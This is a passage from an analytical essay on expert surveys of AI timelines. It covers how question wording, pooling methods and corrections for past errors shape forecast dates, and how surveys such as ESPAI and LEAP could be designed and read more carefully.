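| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculated middle date for full automation is slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

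Adamczewski combined the questions because readers tend to remember one date, usually the earlier one. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. His worry is reasonable, but the combined date of 2073 does not answer any question that respondents saw. If some of them took the occupations question to be about adoption, the combined curve also mixes two different events. Printing both dates would be clearer.

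None of these choices removes the disagreement among the researchers. On the combined question, the middle half of them gave automation by 2048 a chance between 1% and 60%. The narrow band on ESPAI's published charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, which a large sample makes precise even when people disagree widely. On the LEAP panel, about half the spread of forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

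### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP's panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched events. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. That November, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress, rather than the predicted share of the panel.

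Readers objected that an expected share of the vote isn't a probability. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would choose that scenario if it happened, and 20% would choose it even if it didn't. The share she expects is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%, or 27%. A colleague gives rapid progress a 25% chance. He also thinks 90% would choose it if it happened, but only 6% if it didn't. The share he expects is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 6%, which is also 27%. Both would give the survey the same answer, although he thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as she does.

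The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its text within weeks. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction could not fix the answers. At least one participant said he had answered as if the question asked for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

LEAP had a good reason to ask about votes. It rewards accuracy and can count votes in 2030, whereas no neutral judge could say which scenario had come true. But the survey could also have asked for each expert's own probability. Most readers wanted to know that, even though nobody can score it.

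Even the vote may be hard to interpret, because people disagree about what AI can do now and may still disagree in 2030 about how far it has come. Some critics thought the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, because AI in that scenario could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Some panel members thought the slow scenario had already happened.

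### Multiplying by past errors

If researchers have been too pessimistic before, it is tempting to correct their next forecast by the same proportion:

corrected date = survey date + wait ratio × (median date − survey date)

The 2023 survey put HLMI 24 years away. This table corrects that forecast with wait ratios from other forecasts:

| Source of the ratio | Wait ratio | Corrected date for HLMI |
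|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem, forecast in 2024 | 0.07 | 2025 |
| AI matches the best Putnam entrants, forecast in 2016 | 0.3 | 2030 |
| Size of chip features, forecast in 1992 | 0.8 | 2042 |
| Human genome, forecast in 1988 | 1.0 | 2047 |
| Students finish a thesis | 1.6 | 2061 |
| Robots fold laundry, forecast in 2016 | Over 1.8 | After 2066 |
| Computer becomes chess champion, forecast in 1957 | 4 | 2119 |

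The first date has passed without HLMI, and the others are up to 89 years apart. Using only ratios from AI surveys doesn't help much, because those from the 2016 ESPAI alone give both 2030 and a date after 2066. HLMI also requires machines to do every task, so its arrival depends on the last task they master. If mathematics comes early and handling cloth comes late, the average of their ratios is a poor guide to when machines will have mastered both.

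Correcting researchers' forecasts can also mean counting the same surprise twice. Suppose someone had decided in 2022 that researchers' wait ratio was 0.6. In that year's survey, researchers expected HLMI in 38 years, so the corrected date would have been 2045. A year later, researchers had seen ChatGPT and moved their date to 2047. Applying the same ratio to the new forecast gives 2037, although researchers had already made most of the correction themselves.

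In the closest thing to a direct test, Levermore divided all the predicted waits in the 2016 forecasts by 1.5, and the forecasts became less accurate. Researchers have reached more milestones since early 2023, so a new test might favour some correction, but probably a different one for mathematics than for robotics. A ratio also applies only to the forecast format it came from, so one based on people who named years would not suit pooled dates.

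Correcting forecasts with a multiplier could work where the same people forecast the same kind of quantity many times and soon see the results. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), past errors are a better reason to widen the range of dates than to move its middle. For example, multiplying the forecast number of years by ratios from 0.3 to 1.6 gives dates from 2030 to 2061.

### Designing better questions

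Questions about a quantity on a set date avoid censoring but can have other problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes several in the AI Digest survey. Some people based their forecasts for a programming test on an old best score of 55%, although a new model had just reached 71.7%. Others forecast scores on a machine-learning test above its theoretical maximum of about 1.8. One question was about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' persuasive abilities, but OpenAI then abolished the category. A question should therefore give the latest value with its date, any upper limit, and a substitute in case the measure is discontinued.

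Asking researchers for their reasons helps to catch misreadings of the question. Of 33 people who explained their forecasts of AI companies' annualised revenue, nine had clearly used the right measure and two had used revenue for the whole year instead. The other 22 didn't make clear which they had used, so a short check of understanding would have been useful too.

Intermediate milestones give earlier feedback on a long forecast only if they bear on the final date. Results on the AI Digest benchmarks gave no reason to trust one HLMI date over another, because people who expected HLMI early and people who expected it late forecast the benchmarks about equally well. Conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change if a particular result appeared, can identify more informative milestones.

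In 2025 METR tried this with eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. It asked how likely it was that AI progress would become at least three times as fast during some two-year period before 2029. The median answers were 20% from the experts and 8% from the superforecasters. When participants were asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Asking them to suppose instead that AI had beaten people on day-long research tasks made little difference, because many already expected that.

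Nearly all the convergence came from the superforecasters. The result suggests that month-long projects are worth measuring, since success on them would settle most of this disagreement. It would not settle what happens next, because the two groups remained far apart on the chance of extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, even when they assumed that progress had tripled. With only 18 participants, one or two people could have moved the medians substantially, and some seem to have understood the questions differently. Conditional forecasts also can't be scored if the condition is never met.

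To reduce exponential growth bias, a survey can show the past trend on a logarithmic scale, or plot the odds of success when the quantity is a test score. Experiments support this for the general public, but it may work less well on researchers, who already use such charts. The chart could also encourage them to extend a trend that is about to end, as the growth in processor clock speeds did. The survey could measure the chart's effect by showing it to a random half of respondents.

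Surveys should include a simple extrapolation, as should their scoring, because individual forecasters have often failed to beat one. Software could calculate what each person's answers imply and flag any sudden change for them to review. For example, if METR's 80% time horizon kept growing at the pace that LEAP's median expert forecast for the rest of 2026, it would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. An expert who saw both dates could explain the expected slowdown or change one of the answers. ESPAI's respondents also never saw the curves that AI Impacts fitted to their answers. An online survey could show respondents these curves and let them correct a bad fit.

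Surveys should ask about feasibility and adoption in separate questions, placed together so that respondents notice the difference. Respondents can easily forget an instruction to ignore adoption, but if they have to give two dates, they must decide which one each obstacle affects. LEAP's forecasts of adoption have so far been better than its forecasts of what AI can do, and a single combined question would have hidden that difference.

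Surveying the same people again makes it possible to separate changes of mind from changes in who answers. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question on how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale on which 8 stands for technologies like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all these participants, 15% raised their answer by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. Two separate samples could have shown the small rise in the average, but not that individuals had moved in both directions. ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so it can't track individual changes.

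It helps to survey proven forecasters as well as researchers, but adding them doesn't always improve the forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 21% chance to the score that AI later reached on the MATH benchmark. Mixing their forecasts equally with those of superforecasters would have lowered that to about 15%, a worse forecast. By 2026, the superforecasters expected faster progress on METR's tasks than the experts did. Nobody knows in advance which group will be closer, so a survey should publish each group's answers as well as the mixture.

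Scoring individual forecasters may eventually be more useful than comparing groups. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by the end of 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. These optimists' answers to other questions deserve attention if they keep doing well in several unrelated areas, since success on a few language-model benchmarks could be one lucky guess counted several times.

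A survey in early 2027 might apply most of these ideas to folding laundry:

| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| How many shirts an hour will the best robot fold in an independent test in December 2027? (The form shows results from earlier years.) | Checks the forecaster within a year |
| When will a laboratory robot first match a shop worker? (Half the respondents name years and half give probabilities.) | Measures feasibility and the effect of the format |
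| When will robots fold most of the laundry in large hotels? | Measures adoption |
| If the best robot reaches half a shop worker's speed by December 2027, when will one match a shop worker? | Shows whether the early result matters |

### What a policymaker should read from a median

A pooled median of 2047 means that the combined answers give a 50% chance by that year, under one wording and one method of pooling. A policymaker should also ask for the wording, the years given for other probabilities, and how much the researchers disagreed. Adamczewski advises against quoting a median year alone and suggests saying that experts see a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Those years depend on his decision to combine two questions, since the answers on HLMI alone reach 20% in 2031.

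Some medians also depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it does happen, the median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Together, the two answers imply a 40% chance by 2050, not the 50% suggested by a headline saying that experts expect AGI by then. They imply that the chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

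For many decisions, the early part of the curve matters more than the middle. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if HLMI arrived within ten years. It is worth buying if the chance of HLMI arriving by then is above 10%. ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, so the precaution is well worth buying, even though their median date was 24 years away. It might not be worth buying based on the answers about full automation, which don't reach 20% until 2051. A policymaker who gets different results from the two questions has to decide which event would cause the damage.

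Changes between survey rounds can be more informative than the dates themselves if the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for HLMI and full automation both moved much earlier, which is good evidence that researchers had changed their minds. But between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the full automation date moved 28 years later, so the direction of change depended on the question.

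Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a change of plan. One such trigger is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If METR's 50% time horizon keeps growing at its recent pace from the 27 hours of November 2026, it will pass 80 hours, or about two weeks of work, in the spring of 2027. However, a system that fails half the time would hardly count as able to do the work. Another trigger is AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders would find this harder to observe, because the laboratories are best placed to measure it and may not want to publish the figure.
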